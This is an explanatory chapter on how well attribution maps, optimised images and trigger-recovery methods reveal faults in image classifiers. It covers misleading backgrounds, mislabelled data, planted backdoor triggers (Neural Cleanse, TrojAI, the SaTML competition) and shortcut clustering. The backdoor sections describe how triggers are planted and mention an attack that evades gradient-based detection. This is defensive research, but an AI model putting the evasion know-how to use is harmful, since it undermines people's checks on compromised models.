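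Optimised images need the same two checks as gradient maps, one with the last layer reset and one for an unrelated class. Colours and textures that appear in every version have little to do with the class being examined. For anyone who can record activations, the layer-by-layer comparison with photographs is also useful, especially in the middle layers.

Every optimised image should appear beside real photographs, some with the highest scores and some with middling ones, with all the scores recorded. An optimised image that scores far above every photograph may show behaviour that never occurs in use. If it scores below them, the optimisation has failed, which happens more often than one might expect. Görgün and colleagues compared optimised images with the 50 photographs that most strongly activated each of 90 internal units. A MACO image activated its unit more strongly than a randomly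 chosen one of those photographs only about 26% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore rather than to confirm. In the dumbbell example, photographs may not show whether the classifier relies on the arm either, if all the high-scoring ones include an arm. In that case, the optimised image is a good reason to photograph some dumbbells on the floor, with no arm in view.

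## Which kinds of fault the pictures reveal

A picture can depend on the trained network and still miss the fault a practitioner is looking for. The most direct evidence is a 2020 study in which Adebayo and colleagues built networks with known faults and tried 15 attribution methods on them. To study faults in the training data, they used a small convolutional network that tells birds from dogs. When trained on 8,600 ordinary photographs, it classified 94% of test images correctly.

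### A background that gives away the class

To create the first fault, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then assigned 97% of pictures of empty sky or empty forest to the class paired with that background, so it had clearly learned to classify by background.

A map of this network should highlight the background. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each map with two reference images. The first, a plain mask, is bright over the whole background and dark over the animal. The second, a weighted mask, is the plain mask multiplied by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

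| Method | SSIM with the plain mask | SSIM with the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with the weighted mask, while random noise scored almost zero. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can expose a misleading background.

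The conclusion is reasonable, but the scores are a poor guide for choosing a method. The weighted mask compares each method with its own output, so a high score mostly means that adding the animal changed the map very little. VarGrad has the best score with one mask and nearly the worst with the other, probably because its maps consist of a few bright pixels on a dark field. Such maps easily match other mostly dark maps but cannot match a mask that is bright over the whole background. Guided backpropagation scores about as well as the plain gradient, although it barely depends on a network's upper layers.

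Random noise is also a weak control. Maps from a network trained on ordinary backgrounds would have been better, because some of their brightness would fall on the background too.

### Wrong labels

For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. The network still classified 88% of test images correctly. They then compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and the other with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, so a viewer would have little reason to suspect the second map.

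This is not very surprising. Nine labels in ten were correct, so both networks probably learned much the same features of birds and dogs. A map also shows locations, while the mistake is in the name attached to the image. With only two classes there is a further problem, because the two probabilities always add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{dog}} = 1 - P_{\text{bird}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla P_{\text{dog}} = -\nabla P_{\text{bird}}$$

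A map of absolute values is therefore identical for "dog" and "bird", whichever one the network prefers.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction, look more promising for finding mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by how strongly each one influenced the network's prediction for that same image. To find a given mislabelled image, they had to check 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half in random order. They tried this on only 50 images and warn that it needs much more testing.

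### Damaged layers

For the third fault, Adebayo and colleagues reset the layers of VGG-16 from the top down and compared the maps before and after on 200 ImageNet photographs. As in the earlier randomisation checks, the maps from guided backpropagation and some versions of LRP hardly changed when the upper layers were reset. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two methods designed to remove suppressors, had the same weakness. A practitioner who chose them to avoid highlighting suppressors would be unable to notice this kind of damage.

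Plain gradients change when a network is damaged, but someone who has only the damaged network can't compare its map with the original, and both maps may look like speckle.

Such damage can usually be found without maps. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on text classifiers, points out that resetting weights makes the predictions wrong, so monitoring loss and accuracy is enough to catch it. The paper argues that explanations are more valuable for finding networks that are right for the wrong reasons, which ordinary test scores miss.

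### Unfamiliar images

The fourth fault is testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST, using one network trained on such pictures and others trained on something else. If a network's maps for unfamiliar images looked strange, they could serve as a warning.

| Network compared with the clothing network | Plain gradient: SSIM | Plain gradient: rank correlation | VarGrad: SSIM | VarGrad: rank correlation |
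|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.57 | −0.002 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The plain gradient maps look fairly similar, but they rank the pixels in unrelated orders. A row of ten pixels shows how this can happen.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
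| First map | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Second map | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Both maps have eight dark pixels followed by two bright ones, and few viewers could tell them apart. Their SSIM is about 0.99 if the whole row is treated as one window. Their rank correlation is −0.03, because the order of the eight dark pixels is reversed and this measure gives that order as much weight as anything else.

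Unrelated signs can have a similar effect, as they did for Integrated Gradients in the randomisation check. Two maps may therefore highlight the same regions despite a rank correlation near zero, and a high SSIM does not prove that two networks rely on the same pixels. SSIM is more relevant to someone inspecting maps by eye, and its values of 0.57 to 0.70 for plain gradients suggest that an unfamiliar image may produce a map that looks quite normal.

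Adebayo and colleagues put mismatched preprocessing, such as swapped colour channels, in the same category of fault, but they report no experiment on it.

### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use the maps by asking 54 volunteers to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the volunteers through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Each volunteer saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and gradient-based maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

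The networks were ResNet-50s that distinguished ten breeds. One was sound, and the others had faults like those above. This time the labelling fault randomised every training label instead of flipping 10%. The background fault gave each breed its own setting, such as an empty room for boxers and snow for Great Pyrenees.

| Network | Median rating with plain gradients | With SmoothGrad | With Integrated Gradients |
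|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row seems to contain an error, since the average rating with SmoothGrad was 1.31, which is impossible if the median was 2. Either way, the volunteers clearly rejected that network. They also rejected the network with a reset last layer, and the sound network when the photographs showed breeds it had not been trained on. In all three cases the predicted breeds were wrong, and the volunteers said they relied mainly on those predictions.

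Only the background fault was a real test of the maps. The photographs there had the same misleading backgrounds as the training images, so the predictions gave little reason for suspicion. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the sound network and 2 for the faulty one. Most volunteers said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, though some would have sold the network anyway. Integrated Gradients did not help, and its average rating was slightly higher for the faulty network (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81).

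Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective networks from attribution maps. That seems slightly too negative about plain gradients and SmoothGrad, given the two-point drop. But every volunteer saw maps, so the study cannot show how people would have rated the networks from the predictions alone. The volunteers could also recognise the breeds themselves, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on maps in a field they know nothing about.

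Studies of this kind can also make maps look more useful than they would be in practice. Idahl and colleagues object that participants often see only examples that contain the fault. To illustrate this, they removed every negative example containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A classifier trained on the rest did no better than chance on test sentences with that word, getting 47.5% right. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained it, so someone who inspected four at random would see the word at most about one time in eight, however good the explanations were.

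Other user studies are also discouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and others in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images. They also cite two studies from the same year that cast doubt on whether maps help people deal with wrong predictions. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in which attribution maps were less effective than example images on one task.

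### Triggers that somebody planted

A planted trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is a pattern that makes a network output a class the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant it by altering and relabelling some of the training images, as Yang and colleagues did to test attribution methods. On images without the pattern, the network behaves normally, so accuracy on clean test images does not reveal the fault. Triggers are convenient for testing visualisation methods because the experimenter knows exactly what the fault is.

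A gradient map can't highlight a trigger that isn't in the photograph. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images that did contain a trigger, in the form of a planted patch, and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

A practitioner can compare heat maps across classes to look for a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes NeuronInspect, a method that searches for a class whose heat map differs from those of the other classes. This can identify the attacker's target class without an image of the trigger, but it does not recover the trigger.

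### Recovering a trigger by optimisation

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) used input optimisation to find a backdoor's target class and approximate its trigger. The method relies on the idea that a trigger lets unusually small changes move inputs into one class. Getting a classifier to label arbitrary photographs "castle" normally takes large changes, but a small change is enough if a small sticker is the trigger for that class.

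The practitioner needs the network and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. For a suspected target class $t$, the method places the same pattern $p$ on every image $x$, using a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

It then follows the gradient to find a mask and pattern that make the network assign the altered images to class $t$ while covering as little as possible:

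$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x L(x', t) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The first term is the loss when $t$ is treated as the correct label, and the second penalises the size of the mask. Suppose a typical image needs 6 more units of logit to reach class $t$. If each altered pixel adds about 0.1, the mask must cover about 60 pixels. If the network learned to add 0.7 for each pixel of a planted 3 by 3 square, those nine pixels add 6.3, which is enough.

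The practitioner repeats this for every class and looks for a patch that is much smaller than the rest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the median absolute deviation, the statistic for this step. The following example uses invented patch sizes for seven classes, with a median of 66 pixels.

| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
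|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size in pixels | 62 | 70 | 58 | 75 | 66 | 9 | 71 |
| Distance from the median | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 57 | 5 |

The median distance from the middle is 5. Class F is 57 away, or 11.4 times the median, while no other class exceeds 1.8 times. F would look much less unusual if measured in standard deviations, at only 2.4 below the mean, because its small value inflates the standard deviation.

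This comparison between classes is the main advantage over an image optimised for a single class. The evidence is the pattern's size relative to the others, so nobody has to judge whether it looks suspicious. The recovered pattern may differ somewhat from the planted one, since the search is for the smallest pattern that works.

The running time grows with the number of classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives 14.6 seconds per class for a face recognition network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,286 classes.

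### When the recovered pattern is misleading

A small pattern can make a classifier predict a particular class even if nobody planted it. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for a class that no attacker had touched. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane and made the network predict "airplane". That trigger is a real feature, so it is a false alarm only if it is taken as evidence of an attack.

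The Purdue-led team in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on planted triggers, developed a method called Ex-Ray to separate the two cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how it works. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units for which swapping activations between images of two classes also swaps the predictions. It then does the same for images of one class with and without the recovered pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably imitates an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding this step improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

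Recovery can also miss real triggers. *Pick your Poison* notes that the search sometimes gets stuck before it finds a planted patch. More fundamentally, Neural Cleanse looks for a small, fixed pattern that works on any image, but an attacker can instead use a change of style, such as a filter that alters the whole photograph. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this assumption and search for regularities in the network's internal activations as well as in the pixels. Reese and colleagues credit this approach with 93% detection accuracy across several datasets and kinds of attack. They also describe GRASP, an attack that evades gradient-based searches by changing how sharply the output varies near the trigger.

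*Rethinking Interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) proposes input-agnostic saliency mapping, which, despite its name, is closer to input optimisation than to a gradient map. The method starts with a black pattern and subtracts it from batches of 128 sample images. It computes the average gradient of the loss for the chosen class, then moves the pattern along or against that gradient, whichever gives the class a higher probability. A limit on the pattern's overall size encourages connected shapes, and a later step uses the network's activations to remove noise. One picture takes about 19 minutes for VGG-16.

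Akhtar and Jalwana tried gradient-based input visualisation on three VGG-16 networks with planted triggers. In one network, a Nike logo caused images to be classified as "castle", and the pictures for that class contained recognisable traces of the logo. They showed only example pictures and did not test invisible triggers, so the result shows that the method can reveal a trigger but not how often it does.

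### Can people recognise the trigger?

Casper and colleagues tested whether visualisations can show a person what is wrong with a classifier, which is a different task from detecting an attack automatically. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on altered data. Each patch or style trigger appeared in about one image in 3,000, and each everyday object used as a trigger caused about one image in 1,500 to receive a false label. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

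| Kind of trigger | Example | Images with the trigger that got the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Everyday object | A fork in the scene gives "cicada" | 31–43% |
| Style | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |

They then made pictures of each trigger with nine optimisation-based methods. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people picked correctly 49% of the time. No method worked for the style triggers, although these were among the most effective at fooling the network.

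The choice of constraint mattered a good deal. Images optimised for the class logit in Fourier form, a standard recipe, were among the least helpful. The same objective gave much more helpful images when a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse, also did badly with these triggers, which were larger and more complex than those it was designed for.

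Patches from an image generator were among the most helpful pictures. Casper and colleagues optimised each patch so that pasting it into an unrelated photograph made the network predict the target class. Another successful method searched for real photographs that activated the network much as these patches did.

A remark from a later competition on the same benchmark suggests why patches have an advantage. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry by Tagade and Rumbelow, who found that maximising the logit tended to hide triggers behind the class's stronger natural features. An image optimised for "bullfrog" will mostly contain frogs, because they also raise the score. Two other entries discouraged resemblance to the target class, which leaves more room for the trigger to appear. It makes sense for a practitioner who suspects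 a planted fault to search for something that raises the class score without looking like the class.

The entry by Yun and colleagues used this approach with an image generator and beat the earlier record of 49%. The competition also included four secret triggers, and two of the five entries identified all of them: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One was Yun and colleagues' generator, and the other was Nicolson's TextCAVs, which doesn't make pictures. It uses gradients to measure how sensitive a class is to a concept described in words, then ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the compromised network is than a clean one. Both entries relied on a clean network for comparison, which someone who has downloaded the only available version of a model may not have.

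By 2024, people could recognise every patch and everyday object in the benchmark with the help of at least some methods, but they still could not recognise the style triggers. Even the successes may overstate how well the methods work in ordinary debugging. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, and practitioners, unlike the people tested, have no list of eight options to choose from.

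### Automated detection up to 2026

The TrojAI report covers automatic detection more broadly. Several teams' programs gave a suspicion score to each network in large collections of clean and compromised networks. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

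In the rounds on image classifiers, trigger-recovery methods scored between 0.61 and 0.93. The Purdue team's methods scored 0.90 to 0.92 in four rounds, and Indiana University's scored 0.61 to 0.71 in three. Reese and colleagues describe trigger recovery as arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the networks grew larger. It worked best when triggers were small and consistent, and less well when several triggers led to the same class.

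The best results are hard to reproduce with only one suspect network. TopoTrigger, a method from the research institute SRI, favours patterns that form connected patches and produces several different candidates. It then passes their shape, colour and effect on the predictions to a second network trained on many clean and compromised models. Detection accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of those models. A practitioner without such a collection has to rely on comparisons between classes, as in Neural Cleanse.

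The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. These had developed from shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass, so trigger recovery can expose accidental faults as well as attacks.

The table summarises how much each kind of picture helps with each fault. Where no experiment above tested a combination directly, the entry is an inference from how the method works.

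| Fault | Gradient map of a photograph | Image or patch optimised for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Shows it, if the photograph contains the background | May show it, as with the arm attached to the dumbbell |
| A minority of wrong training labels | Does not show it | Does not show it reliably (inference) |
| Reset upper layers | May show it with plain gradients, given a map from the sound network; guided backpropagation does not | May show it, if the class becomes unrecognisable (inference) |
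| Unfamiliar test images | Does not show it reliably | Does not show it, because the picture does not depend on the test image |
| Planted patch or object | May show it, but only if the photograph contains the trigger | May show it, more often with a patch than with a whole image |
| Planted style | May show that the whole image matters, but not which style (inference) | Does not show it in a form people recognise |

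## Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

Most of the tests described so far began with a known fault. In the sky-and-bamboo experiment, the researchers had a mask showing where the misleading background was. Someone checking an ordinary classifier has no such mask, and may not have a photograph that contains the shortcut.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanation methods still help when nobody has named the shortcut. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee radiographs and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

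### Networks that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand radiographs, to grade arthritis in knee radiographs and to recognise ten breeds of dog. For each faulty network, they added a signal (a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. In the bone-age task, the tag marked the class "pre-puberty".

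They then checked that each network had really learned the signal. They took images that lacked it and that the network assigned to some class other than the marked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction changed to $j$. They call the result the spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the signal, $x^+$ is the same image with it, and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 such radiographs, the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

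Three measures use SSIM to compare these networks' maps. Let $E_s$ and $E_n$ be the maps from the spurious and normal networks, and let $g$ be a reference map that is bright only where the signal is.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known signal} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_s(x^+),\, g\big)\\
\text{cause for concern} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_s(x),\, E_n(x)\big)\\
\text{false alarm} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_n(x^+),\, E_s(x^+)\big)
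\end{aligned}$$

The known-signal measure is high when the map highlights a shortcut signal that is visible in the picture. The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where a practitioner has only images without the signal. When it is high, the faulty network's maps look like a sound network's maps, so they give the practitioner no reason to suspect the network. The false-alarm measure is high when a sound network's map of an image containing the signal looks like the map of a network that relies on the signal. A variant of this measure compares the sound network's map directly with $g$.

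The table gives the values for plain gradients.

| Measure | Bone age, tag | Knee, tag | Dogs, tag | Bone age, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| False alarm, against the reference map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | – |

### Do the scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps cannot reliably reveal a shortcut the practitioner doesn't know about. But on their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the tag, the cause-for-concern values for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients lie between 0.32 and 0.42. The faulty and sound networks therefore produced quite different maps even when the tag was missing, which would be unexpected if the maps gave no warning. Only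 guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, comes close to fitting their conclusion, and its maps barely depend on the upper layers anyway.

The low values also don't show that the maps give a warning. Interpreting 0.37 requires knowing how similar the maps of two sound networks are. Gradient maps are speckled, and the speckle can differ between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If two sound networks also scored 0.37, the figure would have nothing to do with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues could have made this comparison, because they trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition, but the paper doesn't report it. The blur results give some reason to suspect that speckle matters. The blur's cause-for-concern value is lower than the tag's, which would make the blur easier to notice, but the maps were much worse at locating it. The engineer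 in the example also has only one network, so has nothing to compare its maps with.

The last row of the table is more troubling for anyone who relies on maps. In the bone-age task, maps from networks that used the tag matched the reference at 0.65, and maps from networks that ignored it matched at 0.56. In the dog task, maps from the sound networks matched the reference better than maps from the faulty ones, at 0.76 against 0.71. SSIM probably explains part of this, because it again gives higher scores to mostly dark maps when the reference is dark except for a small tag. The tag is also conspicuous, and Clark and colleagues found that several attribution methods highlight a visible watermark whether or not the network learned to use it. A bright tag in a map is therefore a reason to calculate the spurious score, which directly tests whether the network depends on the tag.

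### What 200 people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only a randomly chosen group learned in advance that the network might rely on particular spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
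|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people without the warning. That conclusion is fair if "effective" means getting people to reject the network, since 3 is the middle of the scale. But people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty network a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two networks the same. The maps seem to have raised some doubt even though nobody had named the shortcut.

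The warning didn't change the SmoothGrad medians. This counts against the paper's advice that maps can confirm a visible shortcut once the practitioner suspects it. Only TCAV brought the rating down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images, so it lets someone who suspects a tag test for tags but doesn't help them think of the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also looked at a version that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

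### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that maps do contain information about unknown shortcuts, but people often can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier that predicts from a map whether the network that produced it was faulty or sound.

For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. Maps from 70 of each kind served to train the second classifier, and maps from the other 30 served to test it. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on the test maps, so 0.5 means that it found nothing useful. Cardozo and colleagues first considered using the classifier's loss $\ell$, because an ideal classifier would satisfy

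$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. It is 0 bits when the sets have the same distribution and 1 bit when they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for the loss to be a good estimate, so they used accuracy.

The networks classified simple computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcut was either a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients.

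| Image used for the map | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked class, shortcut present | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Marked class, shortcut absent | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Other classes, shortcut absent | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

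On 3dshapes, the second classifier recognised a faulty network almost every time, even from an image of an unrelated class without the shortcut. The same maps had cause-for-concern values of 0.81 to 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would not treat as a warning. Two highly similar maps can evidently still differ in a useful way.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested the measure on artificial maps. An ideal set, which highlighted the shortcut exactly when it should, had a cause-for-concern value of 0.991, and pure noise had 0.996. Their Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.82 and 0.51. The noise value is oddly high, because Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images. The constant $C_2$ in the SSIM factor given earlier may explain the difference. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a usual setting is $C_2 = 0.0009$. Two unrelated noise maps with a variance of 0.1 each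 then give a factor of 0.0009 / 0.2009, or about 0.004. If the variance is only 0.000002, the factor is 0.0009 / 0.000904, or about 0.996. Unrelated maps can therefore get a high SSIM just because they are faint, so it matters how the maps are scaled before comparison.

A practitioner could not use the second classifier as a detector, though. Training it required many networks known to have the same shortcut, even though nobody told the classifier where to look. It might also have picked up side effects of training, such as weaker maps of the shapes in networks that had less need to learn them. Cardozo and colleagues also relied on their own judgement that people couldn't see the difference, rather than testing viewers. Their results do show that when people can't see a difference, the maps may still contain information.

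### When the marker is missing from the test image

Two more recent exercises had opposite results on whether a map can expose a shortcut that is absent from the image. Birchfield repeated the test of the white corner square with Grad-CAM. On clean photographs, the Grad-CAM map still peaked where the square would have been 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. On marked photographs, the Grad-CAM map always peaked there. For a network trained without the square, neither map ever peaked there, even on marked photographs.

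In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom-right corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM on one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep and showed nothing that pointed to the square.

Birchfield attributes the high Grad-CAM figure to averaging gradients over each filter's grid, which smooths out pixel noise. That may be why Grad-CAM did better than the plain gradient, but it can't explain why Grad-CAM failed in the other exercise. That failure may come from Grad-CAM's formula, which multiplies each filter's activation by a weight, so a filter with zero activation in the corner adds nothing there, however large its weight. Suppose a network has a marker filter with a weight of 5 and an animal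 filter with a weight of 1, and the animal filter's activation on the animal is 0.8. If the marker filter's activation is zero in a clean corner, the map peaks on the animal at 0.8. If its activation there is still 0.3, the corner gets 1.5 and the peak moves there. Plain gradients have a similar limit, because an inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back.

A faint response is more likely for a white square than for a red one. Many photographs have a pale corner, and convolutional layers usually surround the image with zeros, so a filter may respond to the corner as it would to a bright patch with a dark edge. Few photographs of sheep have anything red in the bottom-right corner. Bacha and George also looked at a misclassified sheep, in which the network had presumably detected no trace of the square. Neither exercise tested this explanation, but recording the filters' activations in clean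 corners could.

The choice of class may matter too. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the shortcut supports, which here is "sheep". If the map was computed for the predicted class, "cow", the red square would count as evidence against that class, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

The two exercises also judged success differently. Birchfield knew where the square had been and counted peaks over a whole test set, while Bacha and George judged one example by eye. A peak is the highest point in a map, so it can fall in the corner even if the corner is barely brighter than the rest. Someone unaware of the square might overlook such a peak in a single map, but would be more likely to notice if most maps peaked in the same empty corner.

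Bacha and George found the red square by looking at the training images instead. For a given test image, they scored each training image by comparing the two loss gradients with respect to the weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

If $S$ is high, a training step that lowers the loss on one image also tends to lower it on the other. They then differentiated $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels and drew the result as a map. The most influential training images for the misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

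There is some evidence that such maps find pixels that matter. On CIFAR-10, Bacha and George kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and took one training step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083.

The success with the red square probably came more from the choice of images than from the new kind of map. An ordinary gradient map of a training photograph might well have highlighted the square, as Birchfield's did on marked photographs. Anyone who scrolled through the sheep photographs would also have seen a red square on all of them. The influence score is more useful when the dataset is large and the shortcut is rare, because it selects a few training images to inspect. A simpler precaution is to draw maps for training images as well as test images, because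 a shortcut the network learned must have appeared in the training data.

### Sorting many maps into groups

People can't examine thousands of maps carefully. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used clustering to reduce the work in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). They studied classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier based on statistics of small image patches. It recognised horses about as well as a deep network did, but its LRP maps often highlighted the bottom-left corner.

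About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source, and nobody had noticed that these tags were characteristic of horse images. Removing the tag greatly weakened the model's evidence for "horse", and adding one to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues first found the tag by looking at individual maps. They then tried to find it automatically with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts all the maps for a class by similarity. The horse maps fell into four groups:

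- a horse, often with a rider
- a source tag on a photograph in portrait format
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- a source tag on a photograph in landscape format

The second and fourth groups contained the shortcut, and a person had to look at only a few examples from each to see it.

The mathematics is easiest to follow with four maps. Suppose maps 1 and 2 highlight the horse, and maps 3 and 4 highlight the tag. Let the similarity be 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs. Put these similarities in a matrix $W$, and put each map's total similarity to the others, 1.2, on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The eigenvalues of $D - W$ are then

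$$0, \quad 0.4, \quad 2.2, \quad 2.2$$

Two small eigenvalues followed by a large jump indicate two groups. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.4 is (1, 1, −1, −1), so maps 1 and 2, which share a sign, form one group and maps 3 and 4 form the other. If all the maps were equally similar, there would be one zero eigenvalue and no later jump.

Clustering also revealed a fault in the "aeroplane" class that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected their deep network's maps for all 20 classes. The eigenvalues for that class had large gaps, and one group of maps highlighted the borders of the image. The software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably. This is better evidence for the method than the horse tag, because they didn't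 know about the padding beforehand.

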